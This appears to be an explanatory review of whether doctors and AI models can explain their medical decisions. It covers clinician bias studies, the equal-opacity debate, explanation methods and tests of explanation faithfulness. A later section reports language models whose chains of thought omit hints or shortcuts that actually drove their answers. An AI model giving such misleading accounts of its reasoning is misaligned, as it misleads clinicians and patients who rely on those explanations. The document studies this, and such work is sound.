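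Some evidence suggests that people know themselves better than this. In most of these studies, doctors' accounts correlated at least moderately with their decisions. Harries also describes experiments by Reilly and Doherty, in which people judged job offers or possible room-mates and later picked out their own policies far more often than chance. Harries tested and rejected another explanation for the doctors' overrating of cues, that the equations understated cues that matter only in some cases. For example, a doctor might consider a patient's attitude only after deciding that she needs the drug, so it would matter a great deal in those cases but have a small average weight.

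A more important limitation is that judgement analysis tests a doctor's account of many decisions, while a patient usually asks about one. A doctor may be wrong about how family history affects his decisions in general but still be right that he would have referred this patient if she hadn't been anaemic. An equation that averages over 130 cases can't show whether he is right about her.

### Bias that doctors do not report

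The Plymouth doctors were usually right when they said they had ignored something, but such reports are less reliable when the cue is a patient's race. Robinson, Jensen and Hirsh (2010), in *Evaluation of Nurses' Self-Insight Into Their Pain Assessment and Treatment Decisions*, showed 54 nurses videos of computer-generated patients recovering from surgery. The patients varied in race, sex, age and facial expression, and the nurses rated their pain and decided how to treat it. Afterwards, none of the nurses reported using race, sex or age, but regression showed that between 28% and 54% of them had, depending on the decision. They were much better at reporting whether they had used facial expression, which 76% got right.

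The researchers could not tell whether the nurses were unaware of the influence or unwilling to admit it. In either case, a patient who asks "Would you have given a white man more?" gets the same unhelpful answer, "No, I'd have treated him the same."

A larger experiment found a similar gap among doctors in training. According to The Hospitalist's *Pain treatment racial bias common among physician trainees*, a report on a conference poster, 444 residents and fellows decided how to treat 12 virtual patients with low back pain. More than 40% of the white trainees and 31% of the others showed racial bias, but only 6% and 10%, respectively, said that race had played a part.

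Hollingshead's *An Investigation of Medical Trainees' Self-Insight into their Chronic Pain Management Decisions* has the most optimistic result. It tested 20 trainees on 16 simulated patients. Between 5% and 25% of the trainees appeared to be influenced by sex or race, and Hollingshead concluded that they were generally aware of this. The study is too small to support much of either claim. Its test for influence would flag about 10% of unbiased people, or two in 20, by chance. Only 55% of the trainees were right about whether they had used a patient's demographics, which is little better than chance. Hollingshead also found that the trainees' attitudes about race and gender mostly did not predict how they treated patients, so a questionnaire about prejudice would have been a poor way to find the biased ones.

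Questions about medical facts revealed more in the best-known experiment on race and pain. In *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (2016), Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues gave 222 white medical students and residents two case descriptions, one of a broken ankle and one of a kidney stone. One patient was Black and the other white, and the researchers varied which patient had which condition. The participants rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a drug. They then judged the truth of 15 statements about biological differences between Black and white people. Eleven were false, including the claim that Black people's blood clots faster.

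About half of the participants rated one or more of the 11 false statements "possibly true" or higher. The average participant did so for only slightly more than one statement, but 42% of second-year students and 25% of residents thought it at least possible that Black people have thicker skin.

Participants who held more of these beliefs rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the white patient's, while participants who held fewer rated it about half a point higher. The two effects cancelled out, so the group's average ratings showed no racial difference despite these biases.

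The treatment recommendations followed a different pattern. Hoffman and colleagues counted an opioid or similar drug as the right choice because most of the ten experienced doctors they consulted would have prescribed one for each case. Participants with more false beliefs were about 15 percentage points less likely to choose correctly for the Black patient than for the white one, while those with fewer false beliefs showed no significant difference between the two patients. This result is somewhat fragile because it fell just short of statistical significance in two of the five alternative analyses the researchers ran. The experiment also doesn't prove that the beliefs caused the bias, since the beliefs weren't randomly assigned.

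The study does suggest why asking a doctor for reasons can fail even when the doctor is sincere. A resident who underestimates a Black patient's pain will probably point to the X-ray and the modest swelling, and both will be in the notes. The researchers uncovered the beliefs by asking every participant directly about skin and blood, which a patient with a broken ankle is unlikely to ask her doctor about.

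Belonging to the same group as the patient does not rule out bias in a doctor either. Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012) found in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others’ Pain* that both Black and white Americans, as well as nurses and nursing students, assumed that Black people feel less pain than white people. Their later experiments traced the assumption to beliefs about social status, as participants expected people who had lived through more hardship to feel less pain.

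Hospital records show differences in the same direction, although they cannot isolate race as an experiment can. Hoffman and colleagues cite an emergency department where 57% of Black patients with broken limbs received painkillers, compared with 74% of white patients who reported similar pain. *"Morbus Mediterraneus" and its impact on medical care in Germany* (2025) describes research presented in 2024 in which Black surgical patients were 74% more likely than white patients to be prescribed opioids alone. This was a sign of worse care because patients usually do better on a combination of painkillers, although an opioid was the right answer in the ankle experiment. German data on race and pain are limited, according to the article. Most of the experiments described here involve American trainees or nurses treating pain, so their results may not apply to a heart specialist in another country.

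### Why experiments rarely identify a biased doctor

None of these experiments would help a patient who suspects her own doctor of bias. Hoffman's participants each rated the pain of one Black patient and one white patient, who had different conditions. If a resident gave the Black patient's ankle a 6 and the white patient's kidney stone an 8, he may think kidney stones hurt more. The researchers could separate the effect of race from that of the condition only by averaging over many participants.

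A doctor shown the same patient twice, with only her race changed, would probably notice and guess the purpose of the test. Researchers therefore compare his decisions across a series of patients who differ in other ways too, which takes a lot of patients. For example, a doctor might rate how much painkiller 16 patients need, half of them Black, on a scale of 0 to 100. If his ratings of similar people typically vary by 15 points, the average for each group of eight is uncertain by 15/√8, or about 5 points, and the difference between the two averages by about 7.5. By the usual statistical standard, he would have to rate one group about 16 points lower on average before anyone could conclude that race had made a difference. A bias of 8 points would usually go undetected, even though it would matter to his patients.

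Testing more doctors doesn't solve this problem. If nobody in a group of 444 trainees were biased, a test with the usual 5% false-positive rate would still flag about 22 of them. An estimate of the proportion of biased doctors in a group can therefore be fairly reliable even when the result for any one doctor is unreliable.

The work is also slow. *Examining influential factors in providers' chronic pain treatment decisions* recruited about 100 clinicians and students through posters, emails and word of mouth between September 2011 and January 2012. Each participant assessed 16 virtual patients, which makes about 1,600 assessments in five months. Software could produce that many in an afternoon.

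Doctors who take part may not be typical, or may not behave as they would at work. Only about a quarter of the invited Plymouth doctors joined the study. *The Impact of Patient Race, Patient Socioeconomic Status, and Cognitive Load* (2024) starts from the observation that stereotypes influence people more when they have a lot on their minds, as doctors often do. A doctor clicking through cases at a quiet desk may therefore look fairer than he is at the end of a night shift. Doctors can also leave a study if they don't like the results. Kirwan and colleagues mention a medical centre that had asked to join a study of judgement, then wanted no further involvement once it showed large differences in diagnosis and prescribing.

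A hospital could require its doctors to take such a test, but it would have to decide how to use a result that is probably accurate for the department and unreliable for each doctor. Licensing boards and courts face the same difficulty when a single patient complains.

### Why a radiologist seems easier to understand than software

Doctors' reasoning is hard to check, yet people worry more about software. One explanation is that people overestimate how well they understand each other. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, asked 400 members of the public to rate, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), how well they understood how a radiologist or an algorithm examines MRI scans to diagnose disease. Half had to explain the process in detail before rating their understanding.

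| When participants gave their rating | Radiologist | Algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before trying to explain the process | 4.69 | 3.17 |
| After trying to explain it | 2.94 | 2.61 |

The four figures come from separate groups, so they don't show whether any individual's rating changed. But the researchers repeated the test with people who gave ratings before and after explaining, and the average rating fell by 1.06 points for the radiologist and 0.51 for the algorithm. They found the same pattern with judges assessing whether a defendant would reoffend.

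Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would do the job themselves and assume that a radiologist does something similar, but are less inclined to assume this about an algorithm. To test this, the researchers first asked some participants to write about how they differed from the radiologist or the algorithm. These participants claimed less understanding of the radiologist to begin with, so their ratings of that understanding fell by only 0.36 points when they tried to explain the process. The exercise made little difference for the algorithm.

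These ratings measure how well people feel they understand a process, so a low rating after a failed explanation doesn't mean the process can't be explained. The participants were also members of the public who never met a radiologist. A radiologist could have pointed to the narrowed joint on the scan and answered questions about it, so the experiment is no evidence against asking clinicians to explain their decisions. It does help explain why an unexplained decision causes less alarm when it comes from a doctor than when it comes from software. In a further experiment, on hiring, the illusion of understanding also led people to trust a human's decisions more than an algorithm's. Whether doctors and software deserve different standards is a separate, philosophical question.

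## Whether models should be held to a higher standard than clinicians

In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords said that nobody should use AI for decisions with a substantial effect on a person's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of them. For neural networks, this might mean delaying their use until someone found a way to explain their decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that this is a double standard, because doctors, judges and loan officers could not meet the requirement either.

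### The equal-opacity argument

Their case is known as the equal-opacity argument. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets it out in three steps:

1. Opaque models are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.

The first premise rests on what people provide when asked for their reasons. A doctor who says he wants to treat the anaemia first is describing his beliefs and aims, not what happened in his brain, and he may have come up with the reason afterwards. Software can provide something similar by reporting which entries counted most, or what would have changed the result. The woman who scored 7 could learn that one more long-term medicine on her record would have raised her score to 8 and got her a referral. Zerilli and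 colleagues think such explanations are good enough, and they support a legal right to them. They oppose demands to see a model's inner workings because nobody can meet the same demand for a brain.

The second premise is that a model should, in fairness, need to be only as transparent as a doctor, because patients accept doctors' decisions despite knowing little about how doctors reach them. Zerilli and colleagues argue that the standard should depend on how much is at stake, not on who or what decides. By this rule, a sepsis model used in hundreds of hospitals needs close scrutiny, and so does an official whose guideline affects as many patients. Zerilli and colleagues also want regular performance checks on both people and software wherever the stakes are high, including in medical screening. In practice, hospitals would learn much more about models than about doctors from these checks,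 because they can test a model on thousands of cases but can rarely get a reliable result for one doctor.

The argument for holding models and clinicians to the same standard has an exception. If models became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, stricter rules for models would probably be justified, because there would be little reason to adopt software that was no better than a doctor. This makes it awkward to defend a model by saying both that it outperforms doctors and that it deserves the same treatment.

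### Whether giving a reason changes what a doctor does next

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, disputes the first premise. People who give a reason for a decision tend to make themselves act on it later. If a doctor says she prescribed flu medicine because the patient was sneezing and had a headache, others will expect her to treat the next such patient the same way, and may criticise her if she doesn't. So even a reason she made up on the spot can come to guide her later decisions.

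Some of the evidence comes from experiments that defenders of equal opacity also cite. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to justify their choice. Most did not notice and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. But Peters points out that when researchers later asked them to choose again, they kept picking the face they had defended. In a similar experiment with political opinions, false feedback changed many participants' views. These changes lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons.

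A model's explanation does not change how the model makes later decisions. It often comes from a second program that approximates the first one's behaviour. Peters imagines software that predicts reoffending from ethnicity while the explanation program lists age as the reason. The explanation will be just as wrong for the next prisoner unless a programmer intervenes, whereas a person who had cited age would feel some pressure to use it from then on. Patients may not realise this because they are used to people who try to act on the reasons they give, so a humanlike explanation could make them trust a model too much.

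A doctor who starts acting on his stated reasons can still keep an unconscious bias. The invented doctor believed that family history mattered a lot and sex not at all, but his ratings gave family history 5 points and being a man 15. Suppose he tells a patient what he believes, takes his own words seriously, and starts giving family history 15 points. His account of himself is now more accurate, and patients whose parents died of heart failure benefit, but men still get their 15 extra points.

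A doctor who unknowingly treats men and women differently could promise to ignore a patient's sex, but he thinks he already does. In the pain study by Robinson and colleagues, none of the nurses reported using race, sex or age, though many had. People can't correct a lapse they don't notice. Peters takes the rarity of complaints about inconsistency as a sign that people mostly act on the reasons they give. That may be true of openly stated rules, but a man and a woman whom the same doctor treats differently will probably never compare their treatment, so they are unlikely to notice the inconsistency.

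Still, the argument has some use against hidden bias. If a hospital could show the doctor good evidence of the 15-point gap, his stated commitment to equal treatment would give him a reason to change, and his colleagues could hold him to it. A model would stay the same despite such evidence until someone retrained or replaced it.

Peters also defends intuition, arguing that an experienced doctor's hunch may come from reasons that she learned in training, practised until they became automatic, and then forgot. But Peters concedes that people can absorb stereotypes in the same way. Overall, Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than a model's. Peters knew of no study that had compared how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions.

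### Familiar and unfamiliar discrimination

Hill challenges the second premise. Even if doctors and models are equally opaque, their opacity may hide different things. Hill's most extreme example is an AI that destroys humanity because it follows its instructions in a strange way that no human decision-maker would choose. A more ordinary worry is that a model may discriminate in new ways and find new ways to hide it, whereas human prejudice is fairly stable and people know roughly what to expect from it. Hill denies that greater caution about models is a double standard, because if new kinds of people appeared whose minds developed as quickly and variously as software does, we shouldn't trust them with important decisions either.

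The best medical support for holding models to a higher standard comes from the networks that predicted race from X-rays. A radiologist who cannot see a patient's race in an X-ray cannot treat her differently because of it unless he learns it elsewhere. A network might detect her race in the same image and produce a different result because of it, without anyone thinking to check.

But doctors are less uniform than Hill suggests. The family doctors in Plymouth disagreed even about whether smoking was a reason to prescribe cholesterol drugs or to withhold them. Familiarity with human prejudice hasn't made it easy to stop either, and its main benefit may be that outsiders can often work out what went wrong. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* argues that knowledge of social norms makes human decisions easier to understand, even when the decision-maker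 can't explain them. For example, when a medical resident undertreats a Black patient's pain, researchers can suspect the old belief that Black people have thicker skin and test for it. They don't have this kind of knowledge about a new neural network.

Hill concludes that models should be more transparent, but the argument supports more testing at least as well. An auditor who compares results for men and women will find a bias against women whether it is old or new. Problems are harder to find when they affect a group that nobody has thought to check, such as patients too ill to leave their beds, whose X-rays come from portable machines. An accurate account of what the model was using could reveal such a problem, while an audit by race and sex would probably miss it.

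### Software that people can inspect and redesign

Zerilli and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had argued that software has more potential for transparency than people do. The philosophers Günther and Kasirzadeh have since argued that it does. Their main example is the Lion Air crash of a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A system that adjusted the plane's angle relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor failed, the system pushed the nose down. Engineers have to look at the design to learn that a single faulty sensor should never be able to crash a plane. They wouldn't learn this from being told that the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it, which is roughly how people explain each other's behaviour.

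In principle, people's behavior can also be explained by how their brains work rather than by their intentions. Doctors, for example, attribute some neurological patients' involuntary swearing to their condition, not to a wish to insult anyone. But scientists don't understand the brain well enough to explain most decisions this way, and they can't easily rewire it. Engineers can inspect and change software, so Günther and Kasirzadeh hold them more responsible for what it does and think they should make it as transparent as they reasonably can. Even if today's models are as transparent as doctors, that may not be enough. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that this higher standard might be relaxed if it would keep a powerful but opaque model out of use.

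The first version of Epic's sepsis model is a good medical parallel. Its design was flawed because it used antibiotic treatment, a sign that doctors already suspected sepsis, to predict sepsis. Yet an explanation such as "the patient's risk is high because she is on antibiotics" would have sounded reasonable to a nurse.

Their other argument denies that all models are as transparent as people in the first place. A network that recognises dogs in pictures might rely on a combination of pixel values such as

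x₁⁷ × x₄ × ∛x₅ ÷ x₂³.

No ordinary belief, such as "dogs have four legs", corresponds to this quantity. Even if the network would have given a different answer had one pixel been blue, knowing this would not help anyone predict its answer for the next picture. Another program might translate the formula into everyday terms, but nobody could check whether the translation was right. Günther and Kasirzadeh say that the only explanation left for such a model is a technical account of its design.

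This argument is more convincing for images than for risk scores. A patient knows what emergency admissions and medicines are, so she can understand how one more of either would have changed her score. A technical account of an image network might help an engineer find mislabelled training images, but it would not tell a patient why the network classified her lungs as healthy.

### Second opinions, committees and complaints

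Maclure, another critic, objects to comparing one human mind with one model, because human decisions take place inside institutions that check individual reasoning. A doctor works under guidelines, discusses difficult cases with colleagues, and may have to defend himself to a licensing board. A patient might get a better account of her treatment from the whole system than from the doctor alone. If so, the first premise could be true of individuals but false of hospitals. Maclure concludes that organisations should be legally required to show that they can explain and justify automated decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities.

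Zerilli and colleagues anticipated some of this. They cite research in which prejudicial publicity affected judges and juries similarly, and they note that appeal courts rarely question a trial judge's view of a witness's credibility. They also consider it unfair to compare a committee with a single machine, since a committee's decisions would be more transparent than one person's too. Medical complaints boards can also miss a pattern of bias across many patients, because they usually review one patient's treatment at a time.

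Hospitals rely on regulators, clinical trials and purchasing committees to vet drugs and scanners, and could vet models the same way. So far, the FDA's public summaries contain little evidence that anyone has checked models for bias. But a hospital could fill this gap in oversight without replacing a black-box model with one that doctors can follow.

### Evidence that a model works

The philosopher London argues that doctors don't need an explanation if they have good evidence that a model works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still unclear why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible but wrong explanations can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep the disease from returning, until clinical trials showed this was false.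 In a passage quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, London warns that a blanket preference for simpler models "is simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is proof of some offsetting benefit.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether clinical AI must be explainable, and no trend over time. Supporters of accuracy cited London most prominently.

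Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls London's side of the debate the Validation View. Some of its supporters count fairness as part of the evidence. Holm quotes Ghassemi and colleagues, who want developers to test models on as many populations as possible and show that marginalised groups are not disproportionately affected. Muralidharan and Savulescu likewise argue that algorithms whose decisions can be justified are at least as procedurally fair as transparent ones, and give people more reason for trust and a better basis for challenging decisions. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* adds that a justification should be judged by its quality, whether or not a motive lies behind it.

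The comparison with aspirin works only if models go through equally demanding tests. A drug trial measures whether patients get better, while an AUC measures only how well a model ranks them. London accepts this and asks for trials that compare models with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model without such evidence.

Even an accurate model can be dangerous if a hospital uses it for the wrong decision. London discusses a neural network that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. It rated people with asthma as lower risk than the general population, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network's predictions were right for patients who received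 the usual care, and that a hospital should use a model only for the specific decision it was tested on.

That rule is sensible but hard to apply here. If a hospital had wanted to use the network to decide who could safely go home, the hospital's past records would have confirmed that few patients with asthma died. A direct test would have meant sending some patients with asthma home to see what happened. More detailed treatment records might have exposed the problem, but a doctor who could read the model would have seen it immediately.

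### Accurate advice that doctors ignore

Hatherley and colleagues reply to London that accuracy doesn't treat anyone. A doctor has to act on a model's output, and experts often reject advice from software, especially if they have seen it make a mistake or can't understand it. Suppose 100 patients have a heart condition. A black-box model detects 90 of them, but doctors act on only 70% of its correct warnings, so 63 patients get treatment. A simpler model detects 80, but doctors can see why and act on 90% of its correct warnings, so 72 get treatment. (The numbers are invented, and the comparison assumes that the two models raise equally many false alarms.)

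Accuracy also matters less for some uses. Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they would then examine themselves. One said it "doesn't have to be very accurate". Such a doctor may care more about why the software picked out an area than about how often it is right.

They agree that opaque models could bring large benefits and don't want to ban them, but they object to a general rule that accuracy comes first. It is unclear how often hospitals would have to choose between accuracy and a model people can follow. Rudin argues that when data come in meaningful categories, as medical records often do, models that people can follow may be just as accurate as neural networks. Another option is to keep the accurate model and add an explanation. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*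 argues that even an approximate explanation can make doctors and software more accurate as a team and help doctors justify their decisions.

However, doctors who understand a model might follow it when they shouldn't. Experiments on whether people make better decisions with models they understand have had mixed results, so a hospital can't assume that the simpler model in the example would lead to better decisions.

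### What research could settle and what patients are owed

Researchers could resolve much of this disagreement. To test Peters's claim, they could ask doctors for their reasons, then compare how well those reasons predict the doctors' next hundred decisions with how well a model's explanations predict its own. If Hill is right, audits should keep finding biases in models that doctors don't share. Researchers could also run a trial that gives some clinics an accurate black-box model and others a simpler one, and count how many patients in each group get the right treatment.

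But suppose the trial finds that using the black box leads to fewer missed heart conditions among both women and men, and the woman who scored 7 still wants to know why she wasn't referred. No trial can settle what explanation, if any, she should get. London would say that what matters most to her as a patient is that the model works. Zerilli and colleagues think she should get the sort of reason a doctor would give, and Maclure thinks the clinic must be able to justify its decision to her.

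Hatherley and colleagues mention a citizens' jury whose members were less inclined to put explanations ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. Findings like this are useful evidence of what people would choose for themselves, but they don't show that a clinic may refuse to give a reason to someone who asks for one.

Patients may also be owed more explanation for some decisions than for others. Holm accepts that good test results can sometimes be enough, but not when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. In an example Holm takes from Bjerring and Busch, software ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her that the software is very accurate and what side effects to expect, but not why it ranks this treatment first.

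A woman choosing a breast cancer treatment needs evidence about results, such as how long women with similar cancers lived after each treatment. If software ranks the treatments for her, the ranking also depends on a value judgement. Software that ranks them only by expected survival might recommend surgery for a small gain that she would gladly give up to keep her breasts. To decide whether the recommendation suits her, she also needs to know what the software was built to favour, and its developer can tell her that even if nobody can follow the calculation.

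## Asking a model to explain itself

The woman who scored 7 still wants to know why, and her clinic could install a second program to give her a post hoc explanation. This is an account that a person or program constructs after a decision has been made. It is faithful if it matches what drove the result. A sensible explanation is easy to mistake for a faithful one. For example, "Her heart tracing was normal" is a reasonable ground for not referring a patient, but it is a false explanation if the software never used the tracing.

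### Which entries in the record mattered

LIME, one of the best-known methods for explaining risk scores, works on any model that someone can run. It makes small changes to one patient's record and runs the model on each altered version. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving the most importance to the versions closest to the real record, and uses the weights in that sum as the explanation.

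Suppose the clinic's software now contains an extra rule. It still gives 3 points for each admission and 1 for each long-term medicine, but it counts the medicines only if the patient has had at least one admission. The woman has one admission and four medicines, so she still scores 7. LIME might try four changes:

| Admissions | Medicines | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (her real record) | 4 | 7 |
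| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 |

The best-fitting sum gives 5 points for an admission (half the difference between 10 and 0) and 1 point for a medicine. The 5 is wrong in both directions, because another admission would add 3 points and removing the one she has would subtract 7. A simple sum also cannot express the rule that matters most for fairness, so the explanation hides it. Under that rule, a woman who lives two hours from the nearest hospital and has never been admitted scores 0 however many medicines she takes.

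SHAP, another popular method, uses a game theory formula for dividing winnings among cooperating players. It adds the entries to a blank record in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. If the woman's admission goes in first, it adds 3 points and the medicines then add 4. If the medicines go in first, they add nothing and the admission adds 7. On average, the admission contributes 5 points and the four medicines together contribute 2, whereas LIME would give the medicines 4 points, 1 for each. Both calculations are correct, but the methods define "contribution" differently, and a patient who receives one explanation is unlikely to know that the other exists.

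*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that both methods show which entries influenced a prediction but not what the model learned about them. The woman could learn from an accurate report that her short list of medicines lowered her score, but not that doctors prescribe less to women like her.

### Where the network looked

For X-rays and scans, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most affected the result. *PulmoX-Net*, a paper on a network that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories, used a common technique called Grad-CAM to make its heat maps. This type of network ends with a coarse grid of numbers that record which patterns it detected in each region of the picture. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a category such as pneumonia would change if each pattern were slightly stronger, then colours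 the regions where the influential patterns appeared.

Clinicians reviewed 100 of these heat maps, all from X-rays that the network had classified correctly. In 93 the colour fell at least partly on the lungs or chest, and in nine it visibly followed some artefact in the image. That is mildly reassuring, but a heat map shows only where the influential patterns were. A bright patch over the lungs could mean that the network had found an infection there, or that it had picked up the patient's race, which networks can detect from most parts of a chest X-ray. Rudin gives an example in which a network's heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "flute" highlighted nearly the same parts of a photograph of a dog.

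### A biased model that clinicians trusted

A heat map should be more useful when it highlights something plainly irrelevant. The FDA has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in JAMA that tested whether such a review would catch a biased model.

Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states completed an online survey. According to The Hospitalist, each saw nine cases of acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came without advice, six with a model's predictions, and one with the opinion of an imaginary colleague. A randomly chosen 226 clinicians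 saw heat maps alongside the predictions, and the other 231 saw only the predictions.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of several models that researchers deliberately built to be biased. It predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, well away from the lungs.

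On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they had a model's advice.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Out of 100 diagnoses, clinicians would get about 62 right with the biased model alone and 64 when it also showed heat maps. Most of the decline came from diagnosing diseases that patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the faults obvious and expected clinicians to notice them, but the explanations had "seemingly no effect" on how much clinicians relied on the biased advice.

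The clinicians were younger than average and were answering a survey, so they may have been less careful than they would be with a real patient. Six cases are also too few to reveal that a model calls every old person's illness pneumonia. But a hospital doctor would usually be in much the same position, looking at one X-ray at a time with no reason to suspect a rule about age. To recognize a bright patch over a bone as a warning, the clinicians also had to know that bright patches on a heat map mark what the network used.

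The experiment predates the spread of chatbots in hospitals, and other studies have not overturned its result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw heat maps, but the further gain from the heat maps was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias in their methods.

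*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more favourable result, but the study included only cases in which the software's advice was correct. Anything that makes people trust correct advice will look helpful in such a test. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* warns that a plausible explanation can make clinicians rely too much on a model that is wrong. Researchers have to include bad advice, as Jabbour and colleagues did, to find out whether explanations protect patients.

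### Reasons in plain English

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. Many write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. A doctor can check whether each step is medically sound, which is impossible with a heat map, and the steps often help the model reach a better answer. But readers can easily mistake the text for a record of everything that went into the decision.

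*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways in which a model's written steps can differ from its actual computation. A model may make an error in one step and then continue with the correct figure, so following the written steps would give a different answer. It may also take a shortcut that it doesn't mention. When researchers examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, they found that it combined a rough estimate of the total with other calculations. When asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. Some of the Plymouth doctors may have done something similar when they listed textbook risk factors that barely affected their prescribing.

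Bias is most likely to go unnoticed in a third kind of failure, in which something in the question influences the model's answer but the written reasoning justifies that answer on other grounds. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model changes its answer and mentions the hint. According to Barez and colleagues, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

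Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, adding a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" when B was wrong.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Chose the wrong answer in the hint | Explanation mentioned the hint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

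Hospital records contain many accidental hints that can influence a language model's diagnosis. If a previous doctor has written "probably anxiety" in a woman's notes, the model might be more likely to suggest anxiety, and then give her normal heart tracing and recent divorce as its reasons. Her new doctor would read this as an independent second opinion, although the model had mostly repeated the first one.

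Other results depend more on how one defines an explanation. For each reasoning step in turn, Afolabi and colleagues also blanked out the matching information in the question and ran the model again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer, which they take as a sign that many of the stated reasons were not the real ones. But a patient with a fever, a cough and crackling lungs may have three good reasons for a diagnosis of pneumonia, and the diagnosis would stand without any one of them. They also say that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them. Deletions did correct a larger share of the wrong answers than they spoiled of the right ones, but there were few wrong answers to correct, and overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models. Not every irrelevant cue had an effect, since putting the correct answer in the same position in every example question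 barely influenced the models.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge a warning from Zaman and Srivastava that hint tests can exaggerate the problem. A model's explanation may omit the hint and still accurately describe other things that affected the answer. Newer models may also differ from those in these experiments. But a mostly faithful explanation may be no use to a patient who suspects bias if it leaves out the influence she needs to know about.

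A doctor also cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by checking whether the answer is right. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested language models on 150 medical exam questions and found that explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than explanations of incorrect ones. This can happen because a model that has effectively memorised an answer can give it without using the reasoning it writes down. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) adds that a checklist for complete and correct reasoning cannot measure faithfulness. To measure it, someone has to change the input and see what happens to the answer.

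Medical researchers often assume that a model's written reasoning is a true account of how it worked. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers that involved chains of thought. Of the 35 on medical AI, 14 had central claims that depended on this assumption.

### Recommending a doctor by name

The clearest example of a demographic influence missing from a model's stated reasons concerns doctors, not patients. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) asked language models to choose one of five invented family doctors for someone who was new in town, had a chronic illness or was uninsured. They randomly and independently varied each doctor's patient rating, number of reviews, fee, years in practice and several other details, along with a name that suggested a sex and an ethnic group. This let them measure the effect of each one separately.

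Seven models gave 40,068 usable responses. Choosing at random among five doctors would give each a 20% chance, and the table shows how much various details changed that chance.

| Difference between doctors | Change in chance of recommendation (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.4 |
| Fee of $190 instead of $90 | −20.0 |
| Listed fifth instead of first | −6.2 |
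| South Asian name instead of White | +2.9 |
| Hispanic name instead of White | +2.8 |
| Offers telehealth visits | +2.8 |
| Woman's name instead of man's | +2.5 |
| Black name instead of White | +1.3 |
| East Asian name instead of White | +0.3 (not significant) |

The models mostly chose doctors with good ratings and low fees, as many patients would. The effects of names were small and were the opposite of the discrimination that researchers usually find when they send out invented résumés. Even so, having a woman's name helped a doctor's chances of being chosen as much as cutting the fee by about $12.50.

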